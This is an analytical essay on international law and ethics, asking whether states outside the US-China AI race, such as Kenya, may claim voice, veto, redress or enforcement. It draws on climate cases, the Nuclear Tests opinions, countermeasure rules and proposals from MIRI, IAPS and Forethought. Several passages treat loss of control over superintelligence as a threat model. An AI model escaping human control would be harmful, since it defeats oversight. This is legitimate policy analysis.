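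Vanuatu's method avoids the problem of consent, because the General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion by a majority vote and no single country can block the request. Kenya could seek an opinion on what states owe each other when they allow the development of dangerous AI. The opinion would not bind the United States or China, but other governments could use it to judge whether a breach had occurred, which matters for countermeasures, the penalties that an injured state may lawfully impose. However, the judges might find existing law too thin to establish such duties, and a racing state would then cite their opinion in its defense for years.

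### How AI differs from climate change

Climate change is a useful precedent only where the two problems are alike, and they differ on several points that matter to Kenya's claim.

| Point of comparison | Climate change | The AI race | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Nearly every state | Two main states and a few companies | Stronger on prevention, mixed on compensation |
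| Visibility of harm | Measured for decades | Mostly forecast | Weaker |
| Reversibility | Very slow or impossible for some losses | Impossible for the worst outcome | Stronger on prevention, weaker on compensation |
| Time to respond | Decades | Possibly months or years | More urgent, but harder to enforce |
| Who benefits | Nearly everyone, but rich countries most | Mainly the racing states so far | Stronger, unless the benefits spread |

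A small emitter can say that its own restraint would make no noticeable difference to the climate, but the United States and China cannot say this about AI. A nonparticipant such as Kenya knows which governments to ask for care, and an agreement between those two could remove much of the danger. Having so few countries involved helps less after an accident. Emissions add up, so a judge can divide the damage between the emitters, but a single model might cause an entire AI catastrophe. If nobody could identify that model, a court could not divide the damage in the same way.

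American law offers one possible solution. In 1980 California's highest court considered claims from women who had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug during pregnancy. Many companies had made it, and the women could not tell which had supplied their mothers. The court let them claim from the manufacturers according to market share. An international court could similarly divide liability for an untraceable AI attack among the developers whose models were capable of it. This would sometimes make a company pay for harm it had not caused, and nobody has yet applied the idea between states.

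The lack of visible harm is the most serious weakness in the AI claim. The judges in the climate case had decades of temperature records and the conclusions of a scientific panel, which governments had approved line by line. Kenya would have surveys of expert opinion and laboratory tests of what models can do. This evidence may be enough to require a warning, since the duty of due diligence arises once there is a risk, but it would not be enough to obtain compensation, because no injury has occurred.

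Little of the harm from climate change or AI can be undone. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and people whose island disappears under the sea lose it for good. But climate damage mostly happens in stages, which gives governments a chance to correct their mistakes. Druzin and colleagues think there may be only one chance to keep control of a very powerful AI. If so, the case for precaution is stronger than it was for the climate. Prevention should also be more practical, because a company can delete a dangerous model it has not released, while nobody can easily take back a century of emissions.

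The speed of AI development makes the claim urgent, but it also makes the climate route too slow. The International Court of Justice took about 28 months to answer the General Assembly's request for an opinion on climate change. If it took as long to answer a similar question about AI, the amount of software work that AI agents can handle would grow between 16 and 128 times in that time, at the rate the UN's AI panel estimates. A fund for AI harms would come too late to be useful if it took 31 years to negotiate, as the climate loss and damage fund did. Kenya would do better to ask for general duties that apply to whatever developers build next, and for an interim agreement on warnings while the other terms are in dispute.

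Benefits complicate the comparison between AI and climate change. Rich countries burned most of the fossil fuel, but cheap energy helped poor countries grow too, and many still want more. AI's benefits could spread faster, for example if a cure discovered in California reached Nairobi within a year or two. But the profits now go mainly to the racing states, which makes it harder for them to claim that they are taking the risk for everyone's benefit.

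The International Law Commission tells states to weigh, among other factors, whether they could get the same result by other means with less danger. Solar panels and wind turbines increasingly let states produce energy with less danger to the climate. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to develop the same medicines and software more slowly, with more testing. Kenya's best legal argument would therefore be that the United States and China are developing AI too hastily, which would leave both countries free to go on building it.

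## Whether benefiting from AI or wanting to race weakens a claim

If Kenya complained about hasty AI development, an American diplomat might point to Kenya's own involvement in AI. Kenyans use American chatbots every day, and workers in Nairobi labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train its software to avoid it. The government has a national AI strategy and wants a larger AI industry. The diplomat might also ask why Kenya objects now if it raised no objection to earlier models. These arguments can weaken a demand for a veto while leaving a claim to voice or redress intact.

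### Accepting the benefits

The first charge has a respected precedent in the *principle of fair play*, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out in 1955. When people limit their freedom for a joint enterprise, those who gain from it owe them similar restraint. In a drought, for example, neighbours might stop watering their lawns so the taps keep running. Someone who drinks the water but secretly waters his own lawn treats them unfairly. John Rawls added that this duty holds only if the arrangement is just and people have accepted its benefits voluntarily.

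Hart's argument does not support a racing state that says Kenyans who enjoy the products of the race should bear their share of its danger. His neighbours earn their claim on one another by restraining themselves, and the racing states are doing the opposite. A Kenyan who pays for a chatbot has also already paid the price the company asked.

Nozick doubted that benefits create such duties at all. In his example, your neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a public address system, each for a day, and you have sometimes enjoyed listening. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick denies that you must give up your day. If you had to, people could impose duties on others by giving them things they had not asked for.

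The philosopher A. John Simmons defended part of the principle in 1979 by separating benefits that people accept from those they merely receive. A man who refuses to help dig a well, then comes at night to draw water, has accepted the benefit and owes something. Nozick's listener merely received the broadcasts, since he could hardly avoid hearing them. A Kenyan student who opens ChatGPT is more like the man at the well, but a patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans usually hasn't chosen to use it.

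Even the student did not accept the race by accepting a chatbot. Racing benefits her by getting her the chatbot sooner. If it is worth $50 a year to her and racing brought it forward by two years, she has gained $100 from the race, a tenth of the $1,000 price calculated earlier for a 0.1% risk of death.

Accepting AI's benefits somewhat weakens a country's claim to a veto. A government that bought the leading models for its ministries would look inconsistent if it said nobody should ever have built them. It could still object to how companies build the next ones, as a bus passenger can object to the driver's speed. Its claim to a voice is unaffected, since countries that use AI have at least as much reason to be heard as countries that don't.

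Benefits could reduce redress, but only for the party that received them. If an AI system saved a Kenyan hospital $1 million and then caused it $3 million of damage, a court might reasonably award $2 million. The court should not subtract a Nairobi programmer's higher salary from AI work from what a dead patient's family receives.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Foreign governments cannot rely on these benefits. In 2026 Anthropic announced it was extending access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), an analysis for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, takes this as proof that much of the world depends on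 Washington's whims.

Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026). Allies received no exemption. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries affected. Washington first eased the ban a fortnight later, for some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

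The reversal did not settle who decides on access to frontier models. In mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, cited two people who said officials were choosing which companies could use future models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

The US government had a serious reason for the June order, because it feared that Mythos would help people carry out cyberattacks. Keeping the model from attackers might have protected foreigners too. But the order also took the model away from foreign banks and hospitals that could have used it to find flaws in their own systems, and Washington weighed these effects without involving those institutions.

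The cut-off makes the fair-play argument harder to use. Foreign users of Mythos lost their access overnight but remained exposed to whatever a stolen copy might do, whereas Hart's neighbours can count on the water they save together. A racing state would have to guarantee the benefits it provides before it could cite them. Hansson's exception for fair systems of risk-taking would also be hard to meet while one government could withdraw the advantage at will.

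### Supplying the race

A country that helps to build dangerous AI bears more responsibility than one that uses it. *Complicity* means knowingly contributing to another's wrong. In international law, a state shares responsibility if it knowingly helps another state commit an act that would be unlawful for either of them. That rule applies to the AI race only if the race breaks the law, but a government can be morally complicit in reckless conduct that no court has ruled unlawful.

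Almost every country supplies something to the AI race, so doing so knowingly cannot be enough to make a country part of it. If a man races his car through a town at night, the petrol station attendant who sells him the same fuel other customers get has done little wrong. The mechanic who tunes the engine shares some blame, because he knows what it is for and no other mechanic could do the job. A backer who pays for the car, lends the driver a private road to practise on, and takes a share of the winnings is part of the race.

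A mine whose cobalt ends up mostly in batteries is like the petrol station. So are the workers in Nairobi, because OpenAI could have bought their labels elsewhere and they had no influence over what it built. The makers of specialised chips, and of the machines that make them, are like the mechanic. A supplier country becomes a racing state itself when its government commits its own money or territory to the most powerful systems in order to gain from their success.

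A government is not automatically responsible for what its companies do, as Liu and Turobov stressed in their study of supply chains. It is more responsible when it controls the exports, knows where they are going, and could attach safety conditions but does not. It might argue that another country would sell the same thing, but the racing states make the same excuse about each other, and it is especially weak when nobody else can make the product.

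Selling supplies for the AI race weakens a country's claim to a veto more than buying a chatbot does. A government that asks the United States to stop racing while it keeps its own income from the race is asking for a sacrifice it won't make itself. It could repair its claim by offering to stop its own sales as part of a general halt. Even without that offer, it still has a claim to a voice, because it is exposed to the risks and shares some responsibility for what happens.

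A supplier country's redress should shrink in proportion to its share of responsibility for the injury. Suppose thieves steal a model from a badly guarded data centre and use it to cause $1 billion of damage in the host country. If the host government's negligence caused 20% of the loss, its claim against the developer falls to $800 million. If the same attack also damages hospitals in Kenya, the host may owe Kenya compensation.

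### Wanting to race

Some governments stay out of the AI race only because they cannot afford to enter it. They still have a right not to be endangered by it, just as a person who would speed if he had a car still has a right not to be run over. This is true even if a racing state calls their complaints hypocritical.

Someone who has done a wrong still has the right not to suffer the same wrong. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) examines how people silence a critic by answering that he has done the same thing, or that he helped bring about what he condemns. Either answer can deprive him of the *standing to blame*, or the position to reproach others, but it does not show that the people he criticizes acted well. If one burglar steals another's television, the thief must still return it, even though the victim would sound absurd lecturing him about property.

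Governments that would race may also sincerely want a rule against racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would prefer an enforceable agreement to stop. Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb after the Second World War, then abandoned the effort and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its earlier work on a bomb did not make its support for the treaty dishonest.

National AI programmes are poor evidence of a wish to race. Many aim to build models that work well in a local language or keep public records in the country. The June cut-off gave governments another reason to want their own systems, because it made them fear suddenly losing a foreign supplier. The United States created that fear, so it cannot fairly cite the programmes as proof that every other country shares its ambitions.

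Countries that want to race could do so by pooling their resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve real choices about technology. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that some people want these countries to build leading models jointly. Countries that shared computers only for medical research would remain bystanders, but if they raced to build superintelligence, they would impose on nonparticipants such as Kenyans the same kind of risk they now complain about.

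When a government wants to race, others have reason to question its veto, since it may be demanding a halt only to gain time to catch up. It can answer that suspicion by accepting the same limits and inspections for its own laboratories. It does not have to prove its motives to claim redress, because its people's injuries do not depend on what it hoped to build.

### Judge Gros and Australia's record

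The fourth charge is that a state has already approved of what it now condemns. André Gros, the French judge in the Nuclear Tests case, made this charge against Australia in *Separate Opinion of Judge Gros* (1974). He pointed out that Britain had begun testing atomic bombs in Australia in 1952, with help from the Australian navy and air force. In March 1962, Australia's external affairs minister said that if the United States thought it necessary for the free world's security to test in the atmosphere, it "must be free to do so". By 1968 Australia was publicly opposing atmospheric tests by France and China.

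In its diplomatic notes to France from 1963 to 1972, Australia expressed regret and concern about the French tests but never called them unlawful. It first did so in January 1973, soon after the Labor Party won an election. Judge Gros thought that a new government could not free Australia from its earlier conduct. He reasoned that states are equal before the law, so what was lawful for Britain and the United States could not be unlawful for France. He wrote that Australia had "disqualified itself by its conduct". In his *Separate Opinion of Judge Gros* on New Zealand's parallel case, he quoted a New Zealand prime minister who had called periodic tests "essential" in 1956.

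Gros anticipated the reply that nobody had understood fallout in the 1950s. A UN scientific committee had been studying it since 1955, and in 1972 it reported that the tests before 1963 were still the largest source of radioactive contamination. Australia had therefore helped with some of the tests that contributed most to worldwide fallout.

Garfield Barwick, the judge Australia appointed for the case, had been the country's external affairs minister in March 1962. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Garfield Barwick*, he read the mild notes as diplomacy, with Australia trying persuasion first and making a legal claim when that failed. He also thought a state's motives for suing were irrelevant to whether it had the right it claimed.

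Barwick's account of Australia's case suggests a further answer, which is that accepting fallout from one country does not give permission to another. Australia said that it alone could decide whether to admit radioactive material, and that it allowed it in only when a benefit made up for the harm. De Castro, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro*, compared fallout to smoke or stones crossing from one property to another, and would have let that part of the claim go forward. He does not mention the British tests in his reasons for allowing this.

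This answer protects Australia's claim to decide on its own exposure. It does much less for Australia's other claim, that everyone had a right to be free from atmospheric tests by any country, because Australia had supported the British and American tests, whose fallout reached people who had not agreed to it. Gros was right that this was a double standard, and Pacific islanders had a complaint against Australia because of it, but it did not entitle France to drop fallout on Australians.

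The legal basis for his conclusion was also weak. Gros relied on a 1937 judgment about canals fed by the river Meuse, in which the Netherlands lost a complaint against Belgium partly because it had itself set the example for what Belgium did. Some lawyers see the judgment as an application of the *clean hands doctrine*. *Resurrecting the Clean Hands Doctrine and Mapping its History at the ICJ* (Tulsyan, 2023) defines the doctrine as the principle that a state guilty of illegal conduct may be barred from complaining of corresponding illegality by another state. *Strolling by the River Meuse*, published by Opinio Juris, objects that the court had found neither country's conduct unlawful, so neither had unclean hands. In 2023 the International Court of Justice rejected a clean hands defence that the United States had raised against Iran, and said it had always treated such arguments with great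 caution.

It also matters whose conduct it was. In 1985 an Australian royal commission found that the prime minister, Robert Menzies, had approved the British nuclear tests in Australia without independent scientific advice and had not told his cabinet about key aspects of them. Aboriginal people living downwind had no part in the decision, so it would be perverse to tell them that Menzies had also given up their protection against French fallout.

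### Judge Petrén's question about motives

Sture Petrén (1974), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Petrén*, used the conduct of states differently, as evidence of what the law was. He asked why countries able to build nuclear weapons had not tested them. Their restraint would help to create a customary rule only if they held back because they believed the law forbade testing, rather than for political or economic reasons. He saw no proof that enough of them had acted from legal conviction.

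By this reasoning, Kenya's absence from the AI race is not evidence about the law, because Kenya could not afford to join. There would be stronger evidence for a rule if a country that could build much more powerful systems declined to, and said that it had no right to expose others to the danger. Petrén also worried that a ban on tests could divide the world into states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Governments with AI ambitions may resist a halt because it could similarly preserve the leaders' advantage.

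His argument concerns whether a general prohibition exists yet, and he thought the answer could change. He recalled that international law once let governments treat their own citizens as they liked, and that this changed after the Second World War.

Gros's criticism is a useful warning for governments that want to help such a rule develop. A European government that condemned dangerous training in China but excused it in California would repeat Australia's mistake. It would have a stronger case if it objected to both in the same terms. A government that gave its approval in the past need not lose its voice in future decisions or its claim to redress for a new injury, though it can sometimes lose a claim for an old injury by staying silent for a long time.

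### The Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Kiribati

The four charges apply very differently to three countries outside the United States and China.

| Charge | Netherlands | United Arab Emirates | Kiribati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Wide use of AI and large profits from chip machines | Wide use of AI and stakes in AI companies | Little use and almost no profit |
| Supply | Chip-making machines that no other company can make | Data centres and state-linked investment | Nothing of importance |
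| Wish to race | A publicly funded Dutch-language model, far behind the leaders | National models and a stated ambition to lead in AI | No means of racing |
| Past conduct | Export limits that help Washington keep its lead over China | Years of promoting rapid AI development | A record of seeking help for victims of nuclear tests |

The Netherlands supplies the AI race through ASML, whose most advanced machines print the chips that train the leading models. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer, but under American pressure it let the licence lapse before ASML shipped the machine. The government therefore already decides who may have these machines, though for reasons of security and rivalry rather than AI safety. The machines also make chips for phones and cars, so selling them does not by itself mean the country is racing to build AI.

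A Dutch demand that everyone else stop would be unconvincing unless the government also offered to restrict ASML's sales of chipmaking machines. The Netherlands still has a good claim to be heard, and its knowledge of the chip industry would help any body that set safety limits. If a catastrophe led to a compensation fund, the country should probably pay into it. But a nurse in Utrecht who was injured in an AI-assisted attack would have the same claim as a nurse in Nairobi, since neither sold any machines.

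The *United Arab Emirates* is closer to the backer. In 2025 it announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI is a partner in the first phase. MGX, a state-linked investment company, holds a stake in OpenAI. The government is funding and hosting the competition in the hope of sharing its rewards, which makes it a junior racing state rather than a bystander. It cannot credibly claim a veto over work it is paying for, and it should help compensate countries the work harms.

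The Emirates' investments have not given it control. The June order covered all foreigners, including those whose governments had put money into American AI. This lack of control reduces the Emirates' responsibility for decisions made in California, but it still bears some responsibility for the danger because it takes a share of the profits. That responsibility does not extend to most people living there. Nearly nine in ten are foreign nationals with no vote, many of them workers from poorer countries. A Kenyan security guard in Abu Dhabi does not lose his claim to redress because the Emirati government bought shares in OpenAI.

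None of the four charges applies to *Kiribati*. Accepting a free AI system for forecasting storms would not change that, because accepting a company's help does not mean agreeing to whatever it builds next. Kiribati's claims to voice and redress are not weakened, and any claim to a veto faces only the general objections, such as the hold-out problem.

A clean record does not make Kiribati's people more valuable than the Dutch, and their government has much less power to make anyone listen.

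## Whether exposed states may enforce their claims

If the United States refused to consult or compensate Kenya, no authority above both countries could make it do so. International law therefore largely leaves states to enforce their own rights, within limits. An exposed state can protest, sue, withhold supplies, impose trade sanctions, take countermeasures or use force. The later steps generally do more damage, so they need a better justification.

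### Protest, courts and trade

Any government may protest. A lawsuit requires a court with jurisdiction, which Kenya would struggle to find.

States may also refuse to trade, an unfriendly but lawful act that lawyers call *retorsion*. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that customary law does not oblige one state to keep trading with another. It found the American embargo on Nicaragua unlawful only because the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. Members of the World Trade Organization have made many treaty commitments on trade, but they may set them aside to protect essential security interests. The United States relies on this exception for its controls on chip exports, so it could hardly deny that the Netherlands may use it too.

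### Supply chains as leverage

A few bystander countries have unusual power over the race because their companies make things nobody else can. The best known of these companies are ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, adds the makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Three companies dominate that market, two of them South Korean.

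*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries controlling this supply could withhold the best chips from any state that became a haven for unregulated AI computing, and could discourage unsafe development more generally. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position at such a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future they consider. They mainly want middle powers to use this leverage to keep their access to American models, but it could also support a demand for safety tests.

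Withholding supplies works slowly because a company that already owns a million chips can keep training on them for several years. A boycott would therefore do more to delay later models than to stop the current one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would end this leverage.

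A boycott could also help one racing state against the other. China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. If Taiwan cut off chip sales to American companies but not to others, it would slow the United States, which is in the lead, and let China catch up. The United States could also retaliate against Taiwan, which relies on American weapons, and against ASML, whose machines contain American parts.

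Kenya has no chokepoint. It might still gain from being courted, like the "swing countries" in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026). One of them, Kazakhstan, has attracted investment from both racing states, though the report also describes its position as "very precarious". Such a country can bargain for data centres by threatening to switch to the other side's suppliers, but switching does not slow the race.

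### When a countermeasure is lawful

A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally break international law but is lawful as a response to another state's breach. Kenya might, for example, stop protecting American AI companies' copyrights, which it normally has to do under a treaty. The International Law Commission set out the main conditions in 2001, in its articles on state responsibility:

- The other state must already have broken an obligation it owed to the state that responds.
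- The responding state must first demand that the other comply. Unless the matter is urgent, it must also give notice and offer to negotiate.
- The purpose must be to bring about compliance, so the measure should be reversible where possible and must end when the other state complies.
- The measure must be in proportion to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was.
- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

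The first condition is the hardest for Kenya, because danger alone is not a breach. Kenya would have to show that the United States had failed to take due care under the no-harm rule, perhaps by letting a company train a dangerous model without assessing the risk to other countries. If Kenya acted and a court later found that the United States had taken enough care, only Kenya would have broken the law.

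A state's response to a breach must still be proportionate. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a dam project it shared with Czechoslovakia, which responded by diverting most of the Danube into its own canal. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken their treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate. Suspending copyrights worth a few million dollars would be easier to defend as a response to a serious danger.

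But a measure that small might achieve nothing. Antigua and Barbuda won a trade case against the United States over online gambling and asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion. In 2007 arbitrators set the limit at $21 million a year, which is trivial for an economy the size of America's. In 2013 Antigua and Barbuda received formal permission to suspend American intellectual property rights up to that amount.

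Countermeasures by a large group of countries would have more effect, but it is uncertain which countries may lawfully join. Even if states owed everyone a duty to prevent harm from AI, as they do with climate harm, the Commission deliberately left open whether a country that has not itself been injured may take countermeasures.

### Self-defence and imminence

The UN Charter forbids force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise it, but the United States and China can each veto that. Under Article 51, a state may also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments think this permits a first strike against an attack that is about to happen, and others reject any first strike.

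Those who accept a right to use force before an attack usually start from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be no more than the danger required. Israel failed a similar test in 1981, when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce material for nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

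A training run is even further from an armed attack than that reactor was, because nobody in Texas intends to harm Kenyans and the danger may never materialise. The legal plea of *necessity* fits better, because it does not require an attack. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked outside British territorial waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But a state can plead necessity only when it faces a grave and imminent peril that it cannot avert in any other way, and the plea cannot excuse armed aggression against another country.

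Supporters of early action reply that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. If a kidnapper will kill his prisoner next week and her only chance to overpower him is today, few people would tell her to wait. Similarly, if a superintelligence would be unstoppable once it existed, the last chance to prevent it would come before the harm was imminent in the usual sense.

A government rarely has evidence as good as that of the prisoner, who knows what her kidnapper intends. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist. A rule that allowed force at the "last chance" would let any government that felt threatened decide for itself when that chance had come.

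### Whether risk-takers become liable to harm

Legal rules do not settle whether force would wrong the people it hurt. Philosophers call someone *liable to defensive harm* if harming him to stop a threat would not violate his rights. According to the *culpability account*, only a blameworthy person is liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* explains why many find this account too narrow. A careful driver whose car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian has done nothing blameworthy, but it seems that the pedestrian may kill the driver to save herself.

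Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, agrees that the driver is not liable, but his reason is that careful driving is permissible because its risks are small and fairly spread and practically everyone benefits from it. He thinks the pedestrian may still defend herself, but that the driver may fight back. Under a rival view, the *internalisation model*, people who take risks for their own benefit must bear the harm when things go wrong. The pedestrian cannot demand that the driver stay at home, but she may destroy the car as it comes towards her, and he may not stop her, because that would make her bear the harm from his journey.

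AI developers could not easily use Quong's defence of driving, since Kenyans face much of the danger and get few of the benefits. The internalisation model is less lenient, but it does not permit force against everyone who takes a risk. For example, the pedestrian may not shoot the driver as he leaves his garage. By the same reasoning, Kenya could disable an AI model that was attacking its hospitals, but it could not attack a laboratory just because the laboratory's work might one day go wrong.

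Waiting until a car veers makes sense only if the pedestrian can still stop it, and by the time a superintelligence is visibly dangerous, it might be too late to stop it. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate. It seems permissible to knock the gun from her hand before anyone knows whether the chamber is loaded, so force against a risk is sometimes justified. But the usual test of proportionality compares the harm a defender does with the harm averted. If risk is rarely a harm in itself, as Bowen argues along with Perry and Rowe, that test gives no clear answer when the chamber would have been empty.

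An AI developer may also have a good purpose, such as curing cancer, which the roulette player lacks. The care a developer takes matters too. In *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Burri proposes calling an activity foreseeably risky if people may do it only while observing certain duties of care. Training the most powerful models surely qualifies, and a company that skipped its safety tests would have less reason to complain about interference than one that had tested thoroughly.

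However, liability belongs to individuals, and an attack on a data centre would also hurt people who did not choose the risk, such as guards and cleaners. A hospital might also be using computers in the same building.

### A coalition of middle powers

Under a plan from late 2025, countries outside the race would deter the development of superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China to cooperate. Its proponents think that middle powers will otherwise make a "vassal's wager", each allying with a superpower and hoping to stay independent after that superpower wins. An ally would have little control over whether the winner's AI was safe.

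Members of the coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of research were too dangerous and what penalty each would bring. The penalties would rise from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation, and all members would impose them together so that a superpower could not easily single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

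Proponents justify these measures by arguing that AI has no equivalent of the nuclear balance. They think that once one state automated AI research, its lead could only grow until it dominated everyone else. This outcome is far from certain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the counterargument that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent.

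The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. They would have ASML but not TSMC or the South Korean memory makers, and would face two economies that together produce about two-fifths of the world's output. The proponents expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually either superpower could gain an advantage by joining and isolating its rival.

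Critics doubt that sanctions would work on a government that expected to have superintelligence within five years, because it might accept enormous losses for a chance of permanent dominance. Washington could also offer members of the agreement separate deals to leave. Proponents answer that sanctions would at least slow the work and give members time to prepare stronger deterrents, and that the agreement could punish defectors heavily. They accept that it would hold only among governments convinced of the danger.

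### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would put the two racing states, the United States and China, at the head of a coalition that would halt the most dangerous AI work everywhere, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 leading chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years.

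If there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence, including a country that never signed, Article XII of the draft allows a member to act against the project, including by force. Except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker may not seize territory or overthrow a government, and must publish its aims, targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

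MIRI thinks a clear threat deters better and written rules make abuse less likely, so it spells out both, though similar treaties often leave them unsaid. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) adds that deterrence may not be enough, because some powerful people will want to win the race whatever the threat. Members would then have to set aside their rivalries, as the wartime Allies did to defeat Germany, and make building superintelligence impossible.

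The legal argument for using force before an attack is weak. MIRI cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require acting first. Its examples, which include sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the air strikes of June 2025, show that states take such action, but not that it is legal. A treaty also cannot remove a non-member's protection under the Charter, which overrides conflicting agreements. The middle-power plan has the same problem.

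The draft would make bystanders safer but give them very little control. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by consensus and review each use of force afterwards. If either country carried out an attack, the council could not condemn it without that country's agreement. Kenya might reasonably prefer this to the race, but it would still live under decisions made by the same two governments.

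MIRI responds to the objection that few countries would join by arguing that the treaty can work without everyone. Members could deny outsiders the chips they need, ban imports of their AI services, and reward new members with supervised computing power and technical help. But MIRI assumes that the United States and China are already members, so its response does not help a group of bystander countries facing both of them.

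### Forethought's bargain

Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers to bargain instead. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first, but thinks the United States needs its allies' help to be sure of beating China. It recommends that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea give that help in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. It also advises them to host data centres, buy shares in AI companies, and be ready to turn to China if the United States shuts them out.

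If the United States still seemed likely to dominate everyone, exposed states should demand a slowdown and insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to help crush other countries. Forethought admits that this would be hard to guarantee. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could retrain or replace the system, and a fully binding promise might mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI.

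The advice is more cautious than the two treaty plans because it does not treat AI research as an attack. But it becomes more forceful in the later stages, when allies might demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States broke the bargain.

The bargain would also increase allies' power more than bystanders' safety. Supplying chips and hosting data centres would speed up the race, and a threat to turn to China would speed up China's side of it. Forethought acknowledges that alerting middle powers to the stakes could bring superintelligence sooner, and that a world with more strong states may be more prone to war. Kenya, with no chips to sell and little money to invest, would have almost nothing to bargain with.

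### The risks of enforcement

A coalition that attacked a data centre would impose a risk of war on other people without their consent, much as it accuses the racing states of imposing AI risks. Suppose an attack would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by only one percentage point, because the target would probably rebuild or a rival would continue. That would save 8.3 million lives in expectation. If a nuclear war would kill five billion people, as some scientists have estimated for one between the United States and Russia, the attack would kill more people in expectation than it saved if its chance of starting that war exceeded about 1 in 600.

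The answer changes for someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger. MIRI's *Summary* describes catastrophe as the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. An attack that cut the chance of extinction by 50 percentage points would save more than four billion lives in expectation, and by this crude count even an 80% chance of nuclear war would be worth accepting. A coalition acting on that estimate would risk billions of lives on a forecast that most experts reject. It would need at least as much authority from the people at risk as a racing state does.

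MIRI replies that governments frightened enough of superintelligence may attack each other's projects with or without a treaty, and that inspections and agreed limits would make such attacks less likely. This is a good argument for inspections but a weaker one for promising in advance not to retaliate, since a country outside the treaty has made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons.

An attack could also fail. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, Iraq began a larger, secret programme to build a bomb. Intelligence agencies may also not find the right target. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of workers. Western governments learned its true size only from defectors. IAPS expects that China would probably notice an American push for superintelligence over months or years, but that a sudden breakthrough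 could surprise China. Most bystanders have far weaker intelligence services than China.

Milder measures also hurt people who had no part in the race. A chip embargo could raise the price of hospital equipment in Nairobi, and broad sanctions often harm ordinary people more than their rulers. But governments can lift an embargo if they turn out to be wrong.

### How much evidence each step needs

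The evidence should be stronger where a mistake would do more damage and be harder to undo.

| Step | Evidence of danger needed | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | A plausible danger, such as the expert surveys already suggest | Some embarrassment |
| Litigation | Enough to argue that a state has broken a particular rule | Legal fees and possibly a harmful precedent |
| Withholding supplies | Credible signs that developers are taking a serious risk without adequate safeguards | Lost income and retaliation |
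| Trade sanctions | The same, confirmed by experts from outside the coalition | Wider hardship, including in other countries |
| Countermeasures | Good evidence that a state has failed in its duty of care | The responding state breaks the law |
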